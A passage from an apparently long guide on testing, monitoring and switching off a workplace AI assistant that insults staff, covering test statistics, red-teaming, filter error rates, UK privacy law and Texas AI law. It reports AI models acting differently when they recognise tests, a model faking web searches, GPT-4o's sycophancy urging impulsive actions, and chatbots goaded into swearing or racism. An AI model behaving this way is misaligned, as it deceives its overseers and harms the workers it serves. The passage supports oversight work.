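Suppose an assistant produces hostile output in a fraction *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that *p* is low. To find the 95% upper bound, one looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

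The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has suffered a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects.

For the hypothetical firm, whose 2,000 workers have 2.2 million conversations a year, the rule gives these results:

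| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Hostile conversations a year still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 22,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 220 |
| 6.6 million | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 |

An assistant that passes 3,000 tests may have a failure rate far below the 0.1% bound, but passing does not show whether it is very safe or only moderately safe. If it abused a worker in one of every 100,000 conversations, or about 22 times a year, it would still pass all 3,000 tests 97% of the time.

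The last row would require three times as many tests as the firm has conversations in a year. At one reply a minute, one person would need about 60 working years to score them. Even then, the firm would have shown only that it should expect an average of no more than one hostile conversation a year. At exactly that rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 63%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a clean result is strong evidence against common faults but weak evidence against rare ones, and that anyone can calculate where it becomes weak. To keep the chance of wrongly passing a system below 5%, a tester needs 299 clean tests if the fault occurs once in 100 conversations and 2,995 if it occurs once in 1,000. Many of the mistakes a deployer is likely to make itself, such as a careless line in the system prompt, affect a large share of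 conversations, so a few hundred tests should find them.

A tribunal could hardly expect an employer to run 6.6 million tests, since under *Croft* employers may weigh a step's likely effect against its cost. Running 3,000 realistic tests and finding nothing is useful evidence of care, but it would be false to claim that the tests proved the system safe. A competent opponent could use the table above to show this.

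### What the calculation assumes

The 3/*n* rule applies only if the tests are independent, which the paired questions described earlier are not. If the assistant handles one version of a question well, it will probably handle the other versions well too. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and *ρ* measures how similarly the assistant treats them. Suppose the firm's 3,000 tests consist of 120 tasks in 25 versions each, and *ρ* is 0.1. The divisor is 3.4, so the tests are equivalent to only about 880 independent ones. The bound rises to roughly 0.34%, or 7,500 conversations a year. A careful deployer would therefore keep two sets of tests, a paired set for detecting unequal treatment and a random sample of ordinary requests for estimating the failure rate.

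The tests must also resemble real use. Kaur compared 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots with the questions in two well-known public test sets. The test questions were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real ones. Unless there is some reason to think the tests resemble real use, finding no failures in them puts no limit on the failure rate at work.

Imperfect scoring raises the upper bound further. If the judge catches only 80% of hostile replies, 3,000 tests with none flagged are consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.125%, instead of 0.1%. The result also applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test.

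### How targeted tests do better

A deployer can learn more from the same number of tests if it knows where failures are likely. Suppose 1% of the firm's conversations, or 22,000 a year, involve an angry worker, a personal grievance or an old email thread containing insults. If the firm runs all 3,000 tests on conversations of this kind and finds nothing, the bound of 0.1% applies to the 22,000 and allows only 22 hostile conversations a year among them. The firm still needs some other reason to think that the remaining 99% are safer. If it has guessed wrongly where failures are likely, the targeted tests will falsely reassure it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) likewise found that targeted sampling on mathematics questions saved the most effort when a model's failures were concentrated.

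Skilled red-teaming can be even more efficient. Kaur uses invented numbers to describe a campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the result provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean routine tests for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. A campaign counts as a single trial however many questions the red-teamer asks, because each question depends on the previous answer.

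To use this argument, a deployer must know how good its red-teamers are at finding faults. Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a system with a known fault. An employer could do that cheaply by giving its red-teamers a private copy of the assistant with a deliberately bad system prompt. If they don't notice anything wrong with the copy, their failure to find faults in the real assistant is very weak evidence that it has none.

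### Forecasts from small samples and replayed conversations

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to learn more from each test by estimating the probability that each question will produce a harmful reply, because a question that produces a safe reply today may produce a harmful one tomorrow. The highest probabilities rise fairly regularly as the number of questions grows, so one can fit a line to the ten highest in a small sample and extend it to a much larger one.

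When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases, such as requests for dangerous chemical instructions. With that margin of error, a forecast of 22 hostile conversations at the firm could mean anything from about 2 to 220. That range is wide, but its upper end is still far below the bound of 2,200. The method assumes that the test questions come from the same population as the real ones, and nobody seems to have used it to forecast how often a chatbot will insult office workers.

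Repeating test questions is worthwhile even without forecasting. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that failures occurred about 5.5% of the time at the setting that makes replies least random, and that asking each question only one to three times understates the risk.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations between people and an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write one instead. They counted how often the new replies contained misbehaviour and, after release, compared that forecast with what happened. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

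When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. Predictions based on a set of difficult questions that had caused trouble before were right 54% of the time on the same categories. Replay was less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst forecast was for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which is another reason to test the assistant exactly as staff will use it.

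A supplier's replay may not cover an employer's own workers. The ChatGPT data in this study excluded the business version and any conversation with an attached file, so it missed much of what a staff assistant does. A firm that stores its staff's conversations could replay a sample whenever its supplier offers a new model, provided it keeps what staff wrote confidential. A firm with no stored conversations could use public ones. When the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, their estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data.

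### Models that recognise tests

A model that could tell a test from real work might behave better during the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of the large commercial suppliers did best. Traditional tests can be very easy to spot. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but mislabelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests.

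Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one group of researchers changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing the models' reasoning about being tested, while another found that similar changes had little effect on models' answers. A deployer also cannot rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced such suspicions in roughly 9% of transcripts in one evaluation, but a model may suspect a test without saying so.

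The danger is plausible but unproven for hostile output, and employers are well placed to reduce it. They have real documents, real tasks and staff who can type questions as they normally would, mistakes included. Developers of automated audits have to work hard to achieve that realism. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes attempts to make Petri's invented scenarios more convincing by using more computing power and running them inside software that people actually use.

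### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

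The update generally did well on OpenAI's prepared tests of behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who talked to the model to judge how it came across, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because the other results were favourable. It later called this "the wrong call".

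The cause was also hard to anticipate. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for replies users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the training that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's mistake was to leave the testers' doubts unexamined, though it found the problem within days and reversed it. An employer need not stop a release whenever a tester feels uneasy. Testers often have doubts, most of which probably come to nothing, and a firm that stopped for every one would release very little. But a tester who thinks an assistant sounds contemptuous can usually point to some replies, and a colleague can turn those into new test questions in an afternoon.

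Sycophancy can produce hostile output, although it is a different fault from hostility. An assistant that agrees with whatever an angry manager says about a colleague may help him write something demeaning about her. A tester's warning about such a fault would also help to put the employer on notice. OpenAI has since concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch" and said that it will block releases over concerns about behaviour even when the numbers look good.

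### When to test again

A test goes stale mainly because something changes, so a deployer should test again when:

- the supplier replaces or updates the model;
- anyone edits the system prompt, the filters or the settings;
- the firm connects a new archive or switches on a new feature;
- a new group of staff starts using the assistant, or staff use it for a new kind of work;
- somebody reports hostile output, or the press reports it in the same product.

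The first trigger is the hardest to notice, because suppliers can change a model without changing its name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 through the API with another project's results from August, using the same 14 opening messages. In August the model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, but by October it showed more good than bad. An unannounced change could as easily make a model worse, as xAI's accidental change to Grok did in July 2025. A deployer that cannot count on being told about changes should also run a short test on a fixed schedule.

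Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. A fine-tuned model always needs a new test, because harmless-looking examples can have unexpected effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small sets of training examples that looked ordinary but changed a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Machine-learning researchers who were shown a selection of these sets identified a side effect 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A personnel manager checking the firm's old letters would probably do no better. The paper also cites a case from outside the laboratory, in which a set of business-skills examples made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

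*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a practical way to compare a system before and after a change. The tester puts the same questions to both versions and has the same judge score the replies. Most of the judge's biases cancel out because they affect both sets of scores. The tester also runs the old version twice to see how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan used 30 questions on each of two subjects, with six wordings of each question, and could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

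He also found that step-by-step reasoning can hide a fault. He fine-tuned a model on medical advice, some of it harmful, and its answers to other questions looked normal as long as it reasoned before replying. When he switched the reasoning off, the damage appeared. Deployers often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so that change needs a separate test.

Kaplan's short test is suited to detecting sudden, large changes. It might miss a shift of one percentage point, which would mean 22,000 more hostile conversations a year at the firm. But it would probably catch a badly written system prompt before the whole workforce saw the results. A deployer can reserve its larger test for a new model and use the short one for everything else.

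### What a small employer can do

Much of this is beyond a firm with 20 staff and no technical department. But it also faces less risk, because at the same rate of use it has only 22,000 conversations a year. If its assistant produced hostile output once in 100,000 conversations, the firm would expect one case every four or five years.

It can leave most of the large-scale testing to the supplier, which has the data and can spread the cost over all its customers. Before buying, it should ask:

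- how many separate conversations the supplier tested for abuse of the user, and how many failed;
- whether the tests included long conversations, angry users and different dialects;
- who or what scored the replies, and how often the scorer missed abuse;
- which version and settings the results apply to;
- how much warning customers get before a change.

The supplier may not have good answers. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests. Even exact figures can mislead. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful reply to four of 328 test questions, but it had asked each question five times and did not say how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. A customer therefore could not tell how often a user would see a harmful reply. If only one of two suppliers can answer these questions, that is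 a good reason to prefer it.

The firm should then spend a day testing the parts it controls. Two people could try 20 common tasks in six versions each, for 120 conversations, and add 30 more with an angry user, a long exchange or an offensive document to summarise. At about three minutes each, the 150 conversations would take the pair roughly four hours if they split them. They could use the afternoon to repeat any tests with suspicious results, correct the system prompt and turn off features that nobody needs.

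Even if all 150 questions were independent, a clean result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 2%, so the firm could not conclude that abuse is rare. But a fault that affected one reply in 20 would almost certainly show up. A small employer is most likely to cause that kind of fault itself, through its own instructions or files, and such a fault would not appear in any supplier's report. The firm should save the questions, the replies and the date, along with a note of what it changed. It can then repeat the same 150 questions when the supplier announces a new model.

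## Monitoring, complaints and switching the system off

An assistant that produced hostile output in one of every 100,000 conversations would very probably pass any test the hypothetical firm could afford, but it would still send workers hostile replies about 22 times a year. The firm can limit the harm only by noticing these replies in daily use and acting on them. It also needs to record each step it takes, because harassment law gives a lot of weight to when an employer learned of a problem and how it reacted.

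### One reply, from output to correction

Suppose a worker asks the assistant to summarise her absence record, and the summary includes a demeaning remark about her race.

An automatic filter scores the reply before it appears and holds it back if the score is above a threshold. This remark is condescending rather than crude, so it scores too low to be held back, and she sees it. The stored score is still useful evidence that a filter was running and that it lets remarks of this kind through.

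The system saves the conversation together with the model version, the system prompt in force and the documents the assistant retrieved. Without those details, nobody could work out later whether the remark came from the model, the firm's instructions or an old email.

An employee presses a report button beside the AI's reply. The button sends the reply, lets her choose how much of the rest of the conversation to share, and records the time. The firm would then find it hard to deny that it had notice. She also needs another way to report, because the administrator who receives the reports may have written the instruction that caused the reply. Baker McKenzie (2026), summarising research for the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), advises employers to offer at least two routes. HSF Kramer, another law firm, says the research recommends one internal route, one external route and a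 way to report anonymously.

The report goes to a named person, or a deputy, who can switch the assistant off. It must not stop with someone who doesn't pass it on, as the waitresses' complaints did in Racine. The best evidence that the route works is how quickly this person opens a report. The firm can send a made-up report to measure this before anyone has been hurt.

Somebody then speaks to the worker the same day and lets her do the task another way. The firm should keep a dated note of what it offered her. In an example from Acas's *Sexual harassment*, an employee called Jo complains about a co-owner's comments, and a supervisor offers to change Jo's duties but says that Jo will need to "toughen up". Acas lists this among several failures and thinks the employer is very unlikely to have taken all reasonable steps. A manager who excused one worker from using the assistant but told her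 not to take software personally would be making much the same mistake. Acas also expects steps that apply across the whole organisation, so the firm must also consider the other 1,999 workers.

The named person then decides whether to leave the assistant running, restrict it or switch it off. If the remark came from an old email thread, disconnecting that archive may be enough. If nobody can find the cause, turning off the feature she was using is safer. The firm should write down the decision, the time and the reasons, particularly if it leaves the assistant on.

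It also sends the supplier the reply and the settings, without the worker's name, and asks whether other customers have seen anything similar. The supplier's answer, or failure to answer, will be relevant when the contract comes up for renewal.

An administrator has to replay the worker's request many times before the repair as well as after it. If 6 of 50 replays produce a hostile reply before the repair and none of 50 do afterwards, the repair very probably worked, because at the old rate 50 replays in a row without a hostile reply would happen less than once in 500 attempts. But if none of the first 50 produced a hostile reply either, the later 50 don't show whether the repair worked.

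Finally, the firm tells the worker in writing what it found and what it changed, which is easy to forget once the technical problem has gone away. A worker who hears nothing has no reason to believe that reporting leads to action. HRreview's *Low harassment reporting may hide workplace misconduct, employers warned* says employers should ask whether staff trust the reporting process and believe that action will follow.

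### How many false alarms a filter raises

Most of this sequence depends on somebody noticing the reply. A filter could do that without relying on the worker, but it could also produce many false alarms. Suppose the firm's filter catches 95% of hostile replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. In a year, it would find about 21 of the 22 hostile conversations but also flag about 11,000 of the nearly 2.2 million harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 500 would be real.

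The filter is reasonably good, but harmless conversations outnumber hostile ones by 100,000 to 1, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than real cases.

Over 220 working days, the firm would get 50 false alarms a day and a real one about once a fortnight. At a minute each, one person could check them in less than an hour a day, which the firm could easily afford, but keeping that person alert is harder. A reviewer who has dismissed 500 harmless conversations in a row may well dismiss the next one too, even if it is real. Each of the 11,000 false alarms is also a conversation that a colleague had no particular reason to expect anyone to read.

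### Error rates in recent tests

The assumed figures favour the filter. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 filters on replies from four language models, and 45% of the replies were unsafe. The best-balanced filter missed 10.6% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. At those rates, the firm's filter would catch about 20 hostile replies and raise about 325,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 16,500 would be correct. In *Exstill* (2026), four filters wrongly flagged between 9.8% and 29.2% of harmless items.

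Office work should cause fewer false alarms than the *TRACE* test, in which more than half of the requests were unsafe and many used tricks to get past a model's safeguards. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a research filter that wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of harmless requests on average. It flagged none of the harmless requests about programming or school mathematics, but 3–6% of those in Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that looks more like office work. The filter reads the model's internal activity, which a deployer normally cannot see when the supplier runs the model.

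These tests covered many kinds of unsafe content. A filter built only for harassment might raise fewer false alarms, but it would probably miss more of the quieter abuse. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) examines discussions between people on GitHub, the code-sharing site, where hostility is often dismissive or passive-aggressive. It tested a large language model on 898 conversations that people had already labelled. The model correctly classified all 696 civil ones but missed half of the 202 hostile ones.

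### Blocking a reply without reading it

If the filter discards a flagged reply and has the assistant write another before the worker sees anything, nobody has to read the flags. On the original assumptions, each worker would then get five or six slightly delayed replies a year because of the 11,000 false alarms, and only about one hostile reply a year would get through. Unlike an alert, blocking also prevents harassment, and the British defence is about prevention. With the error rate in *TRACE*, however, the filter would discard about one harmless reply in seven, and staff would soon want it removed.

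The filter would make more mistakes on harmless requests that look toxic. *Exstill* found that one family of filters flagged 73–82% of a thousand such requests, and another filter flagged 91%. A worker makes this kind of request when she asks the assistant to help her describe a colleague's racist remarks for a grievance. A blocking filter might prevent her from getting help, and an alerting one might send her draft to a reviewer who is friendly with the colleague. The firm should test its filter on such requests before relying on it.

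### Second checks, samples and reports

A second check on the flagged conversations can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and only 5% of the false ones, 21 real flags and 11,000 false ones are reduced to about 19 and 550. One flag in 30 is then real, and the reviewer sees two or three flags a day. The second check also discards about two real cases, in addition to those the first check missed.

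That calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and it may not. When Rahman and colleagues ran a second language model on the same 898 conversations, it disagreed with the first on 87 of them, but those disagreements revealed only about 5% of the first model's errors. The first model's own confidence score did little better. A small statistical model that the researchers trained to recognise confusing conversations, such as those that grew tense without open insults, found 69% of the errors.

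They then applied the method to 124,757 GitHub conversations. It sent 1,874 of them (1.5%) to two human reviewers, who needed about 16 hours and found 155 hostile conversations that the language model had passed as civil. To estimate how many the process still missed, the researchers read a random sample of 4,800 conversations that both the language model and the second check had passed. Four were hostile, which suggests that the full collection contained about 100 more hostile conversations beyond the 946 they had found.

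A deployer should especially copy the last step, because a filter's records don't include what it missed. But hostility was about 760 times as common on GitHub as in the hypothetical firm, where a sample of 4,800 conversations would have less than a 5% chance of containing a hostile reply. Random sampling would instead help the firm catch a fault that suddenly affects many conversations. If a careless change to the system prompt made 1% of replies hostile, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

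Worker reports reveal fewer cases than a good filter but require almost no reading. The table compares the methods over a year, assuming that all 22 hostile replies reach a worker and that one worker in five reports them.

| Method | Hostile replies found, out of 22 | Conversations somebody reads |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with alerts | 21 | 11,000 |
| Filter and second check | 19 | 570 |
| Random sample of 1% | 0.2 on average | 22,000 |
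| Worker reports | 4 | 4, plus any mistaken reports |

The methods also find different problems. The two automatic checks together would miss about three hostile replies a year, and there is roughly an even chance that a worker would report at least one of them. She would also explain why the remark hurt, which a score cannot show. If the firm can afford only one measure besides a blocking filter, it should choose the report button.

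### Why few complaints prove little

An unused report button is not evidence that the assistant behaves well. According to the Morning Star's *Employers urged to do more to combat harassment at work*, the EHRC warned in June 2026 that organisations should not use the number of harassment reports to decide whether they have a problem. Low numbers may mean that staff feel unable to report. HSF Kramer notes that reports may rise when a workplace improves.

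Surveys support the warning. *UK Harassment Law Is Changing in Three Months*, by Adom and Oyekanmi, cites Acas research in which 44% of working-age adults experienced conflict at work in a year but only 9% pursued a formal complaint. Research at Flinders University in Australia, described in B2B News' *Workplace harassment reporting remains rare, study says* (2026), puts formal reporting of workplace sexual harassment at around 20%. Its lead author, Annabelle Neall, said people kept quiet because of "internal struggles" as well as fear of losing their jobs. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, found that union members were significantly more likely to report sexual harassment, but only 32% of those affected had done so.

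These rates show that a year without reports is weak evidence that the system sent no hostile replies. If nobody reports anything all year, and one worker in five would report a hostile reply, the rule used for clean tests gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 0.2, or 15 hostile replies in the year. If only one in twenty would report it, the bound is 60. The firm does not know which reporting rate applies to its own staff.

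Nobody appears to have studied whether workers report abuse by software. They might report it more readily than abuse by a person, since the assistant cannot retaliate and has no friends in management. But a worker might dismiss the remark as a glitch or feel foolish for being upset by a program. She may expect people to blame her wording, as some of the mock jurors did. She may also hesitate to share the conversation if it includes something private, such as a question about her health.

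The EHRC's research recommends looking beyond complaints to staff surveys, turnover and absence. A firm that deploys an assistant could survey all staff anonymously each quarter, asking whether the assistant has offended them and whether they reported it. The answers would give the firm its own rough reporting rate. Staff should also be able to use the report button without filling in a long form. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade gives "a clear reporting policy" as an example of a reasonable step against sexual harassment, and a clear policy should be easy for workers to find.

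### What an employer may read

Since complaints reveal so little, a cautious employer might want to read everything, but in the United Kingdom data-protection law limits monitoring. *Data protection and monitoring workers*, published by the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, accepts that employers may monitor staff, but they must have a clear purpose and use the least intrusive means of achieving it. They should not monitor "just in case". They must tell workers what they collect and why, and can seldom justify monitoring them secretly.

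Conversations with an assistant are unusually sensitive because staff ask about sick pay, time off for prayer and how to word a grievance. Data-protection law gives extra protection to information about race, religion, health, trade union membership and sexual orientation, and this list overlaps heavily with the characteristics that harassment law protects. A firm looking for racist or homophobic replies will therefore almost inevitably collect such information, and it needs an additional legal ground to do so. Consent will rarely be enough, because the ICO thinks workers usually have no real choice. The employer's legal duties on harassment are a more promising ground, but the employer must identify the specific duty and have a suitable policy document in place.

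The firm should also assess the effect on privacy before it starts monitoring. According to the law firm BCLP, the ICO requires such an assessment for any monitoring tool that uses analytics to make inferences, predictions or decisions. A filter that scores conversations for hostility seems to qualify. The ICO also expects the employer to consult workers or their union while planning, or to record why it did not. A union representative can tell the firm which conversations staff would be most upset to find somebody reading. These details may change, because the ICO is reviewing its *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*, which covers emails and messages, after Parliament amended the law in 2025.

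Employers elsewhere in Europe face similar and sometimes stricter limits. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has the same principles of purpose and minimal collection, and Article 88 lets member states add rules for the workplace. In Germany, a works council, the elected body that represents staff, has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. An employer with a works council would therefore normally need its agreement before switching on a filter that logs who said what.

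The European Court of Human Rights, whose case law also matters in Britain, decided a closely similar case in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had dismissed an engineer after reading messages he had sent to his brother and fiancée from a work account. The court found that the Romanian courts had not properly protected his private life. They should have asked whether the company had warned him beforehand about the extent of the monitoring, whether it had a good reason to read the contents of his messages, and whether it could have used a less intrusive method. An employer that reviews staff conversations with an AI assistant should be able to answer the same questions.

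### Less intrusive designs

The ICO gives the example of an employer that blocks certain websites and so avoids monitoring who visits them. A filter that blocks certain replies from an assistant applies the same idea. The firm would need to keep only daily counts of blocked replies, without names. If the count jumped from 50 a day to 150, the firm would know that something had changed but not what caused it.

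An employer that wants more detail could show the reviewer only the assistant's reply, without the worker's name or question. The reply alone would be enough to recognise most slurs. It would be less useful for telling an insult from a summary that accurately quotes one, so the reviewer would need a way to open the rest of the conversation after recording a reason. Showing only the offending sentence would be better still, but current filters are bad at finding it. Wu and colleagues compared the passages that filters flagged as evidence with those in the reference labels, and the best filter scored under 14 out of 100 on replies.

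Closer monitoring is easier to justify when it follows a report and lasts only a short time. In another of the ICO's examples, an employer investigating thefts from a changing room puts a camera outside the door instead of inside, and removes it when the investigation ends. Similarly, if a firm's assistant insulted someone while summarising absence records, the firm could review that feature for two weeks and leave everyone else's conversations alone.

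If the firm deletes stored conversations quickly, a worker who complains two months later may have no proof, but if it keeps everything for years, it holds a large collection of private questions for no definite reason. A sensible compromise is to keep conversations until the time for bringing a claim has passed, but lock them so that nobody can open one without a report or a flag. The firm should also forbid managers to use them for appraisals, because staff who suspect that the records will count against them will be less honest with the assistant and report fewer problems.

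Such an arrangement also helps an employer if it is asked what it should have known. A firm that locked its records to protect privacy, told staff how to report problems and acted on their reports can reasonably explain why it did not know about one hostile reply among two million conversations. It would find it much harder to explain why nobody opened an alert that the filter raised. An employer should therefore not switch on alerts that it has no staff to read.

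### How quickly companies have switched chatbots off

No employer is known to have withdrawn a staff assistant because it abused a worker. The nearest well-documented case involves a customer. Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer* reports that Ashley Beauchamp could not get the delivery firm DPD's chatbot to find his parcel. He asked it for a joke, then got it to swear and write a poem about how bad DPD was. He posted the exchange on X on 18 January 2024. The Independent's *Delivery firm’s AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* reports that DPD said two days later that it had quickly disabled the chatbot's AI element after an error with a system update. By the time that article appeared, the screenshots had more than a million views.

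DPD therefore acted within about two days of the post, and perhaps much sooner. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), the company said the error had followed an update "yesterday" and that it had "immediately disabled" the AI element, but those words don't give exact times. A tribunal would want to know when somebody at the company learned of the problem and when the chatbot stopped, and an employer's logs should record both.

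A commentary from the University of Sydney (2026) blames companies such as DPD for launching AI systems without adequate oversight. That is a little harsh, since DPD said it had used an AI element for years before the faulty update. DPD had also built the chatbot so that the AI part could be turned off separately, which makes it much easier to decide quickly to switch it off. An employer can make that decision easier too by keeping ordinary search and human help available when the assistant is off. The incident would make a weak harassment case because Beauchamp had asked for the swearing.

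Other operators have taken from hours to weeks to act. Microsoft withdrew Tay, an experimental chatbot on Twitter, within a day of its launch in March 2016, after users got it to post racist messages. The South Korean company Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee Luda in January 2021, about three weeks after launch, after complaints about its demeaning remarks about minorities. The faulty update to Grok in July 2025 was live for 16 hours.

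All these companies' chatbots misbehaved in public or in front of customers who posted screenshots, so outsiders exposed the problem. An employer will not have that help, because when a staff assistant insults an employee, only she sees it. If she doesn't report it and the filter misses the reply, the fault could continue for months. Even a firm that could switch the assistant off in five minutes would not know that it needed to.

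### How long an employer should have

No court has set a deadline for acting on hostile output. Under American law, employers are expected to correct it promptly. In either country, each day of delay makes a second complaint more likely.

The chance of another hostile conversation depends on how common the fault is. The firm's staff have 10,000 conversations a day. If one in 100,000 is hostile, the next one is on average ten working days away. If a change to the system prompt has raised the rate to one in 1,000, there will be about ten more by the next morning. At ten on that Tuesday, the firm does not know which rate applies.

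However, the firm can quickly find out how often the worker's request gets a hostile reply. A script can replay it 300 times in an hour or two, and somebody can check whether the prompt, the model or the connected archives have changed recently. If none of the 300 replies is hostile, the request probably produces a hostile reply less than 1% of the time, and the firm can reasonably leave the assistant running while it investigates. If several are hostile, it should turn off the feature at once.

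It is therefore reasonable to expect a large employer to decide by the end of the same working day whether to restrict the assistant. If the remark was severe, or a second worker has reported something similar, the firm should pause the feature first and investigate afterwards. It should also tell the supplier the same day. A week is reasonable for the full retest and the written answer to the worker, because those take longer and delaying them exposes nobody to further abuse if the faulty feature is already off. A firm of 20 people may need until the next day to reach whoever looks after its software, but it can tell everyone to stop using the assistant in the meantime.

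Switching the assistant off can also cause harm. A worker with a disability may rely on it to read or draft documents, and removing it without an alternative could breach the employer's duty to make reasonable adjustments for her. A rule that one report shuts down everything would also let one person stop work across the firm with a prank report. Both problems are smaller if the firm can turn off one feature at a time.

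The timetable fails if nobody is on duty. The Grok update went live at about 11 p.m., and many firms have staff who work nights or weekends. An employer that cannot keep a named person available could set the system to suspend a feature after two reports in an hour, until somebody with authority has looked at the reports.

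## Laws that already treat AI testing as a defence: Texas, California, Colorado and the European Union

No court has decided how much testing or monitoring an employer owes staff who use its AI assistant, but some legislators have begun to write testing into law. Texas protects certain defendants who find a violation by testing their own system. In California, a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias and how well. Colorado enacted a testing defence in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The European Union has no such defence, though it will require some deployers to take similar precautions. Most of these rules concern decisions about people, such as whom to hire or promote, so they are poorly suited to cases where an assistant insults a worker.

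### Texas: finding the violation yourself

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state. Section 552.056 forbids them to develop or deploy a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". Evidence that a system affects some groups worse than others does not by itself prove intent.

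Under section 552.105(e), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through feedback, through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing", or by following state agencies' guidelines. The section also protects a defendant that discovers the violation through an internal review, if the defendant substantially complies with the generative AI profile of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or another recognised framework.

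DLA Piper (2025) treats compliance with the NIST profile as a safe harbour in its own right, so a company that follows the profile is protected whether or not it discovers a fault. Legislators may have meant that, but they put the NIST condition inside the clause on internal review. Read literally, the clause does not protect an employer that followed the profile but never found the fault.

More strangely, the literal wording requires the defendant to discover the violation but apparently not to correct it. A judge would probably be reluctant to excuse an employer that found a violation and carried on. Most defendants will have a reason to correct it anyway, because the attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing and cannot sue if the defendant cures the violation in that time, documents the cure and makes any necessary changes to its policies. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000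 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one.

The Act hardly applies to accidental hostile output. The hypothetical firm did not deploy its assistant to discriminate, so it has not violated section 552.056 and needs no defence. An employer that deliberately told its assistant to demean workers of one race could not plausibly claim to have discovered this by testing. But the defence might help a company whose red-teamers found that an administrator had secretly added a racist instruction to the system prompt.

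Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and the defence applies only in those suits, so it would not protect the firm if the worker sued under Title VII. She might also find it hard to complain to the attorney general, because the online complaint page is for consumers and the Act's definition of a consumer excludes "an individual acting in a commercial or employment context".

Section 552.103 may be more useful to employers. It lists what the attorney general may request during an investigation, including the measures a company uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations, and a description of monitoring and user safeguards after deployment. A deployer may also have to describe how it handles problems that arise in use. An employer that kept these records would also have much of the evidence it needed to defend against a harassment claim.

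### What NIST asks organisations to do
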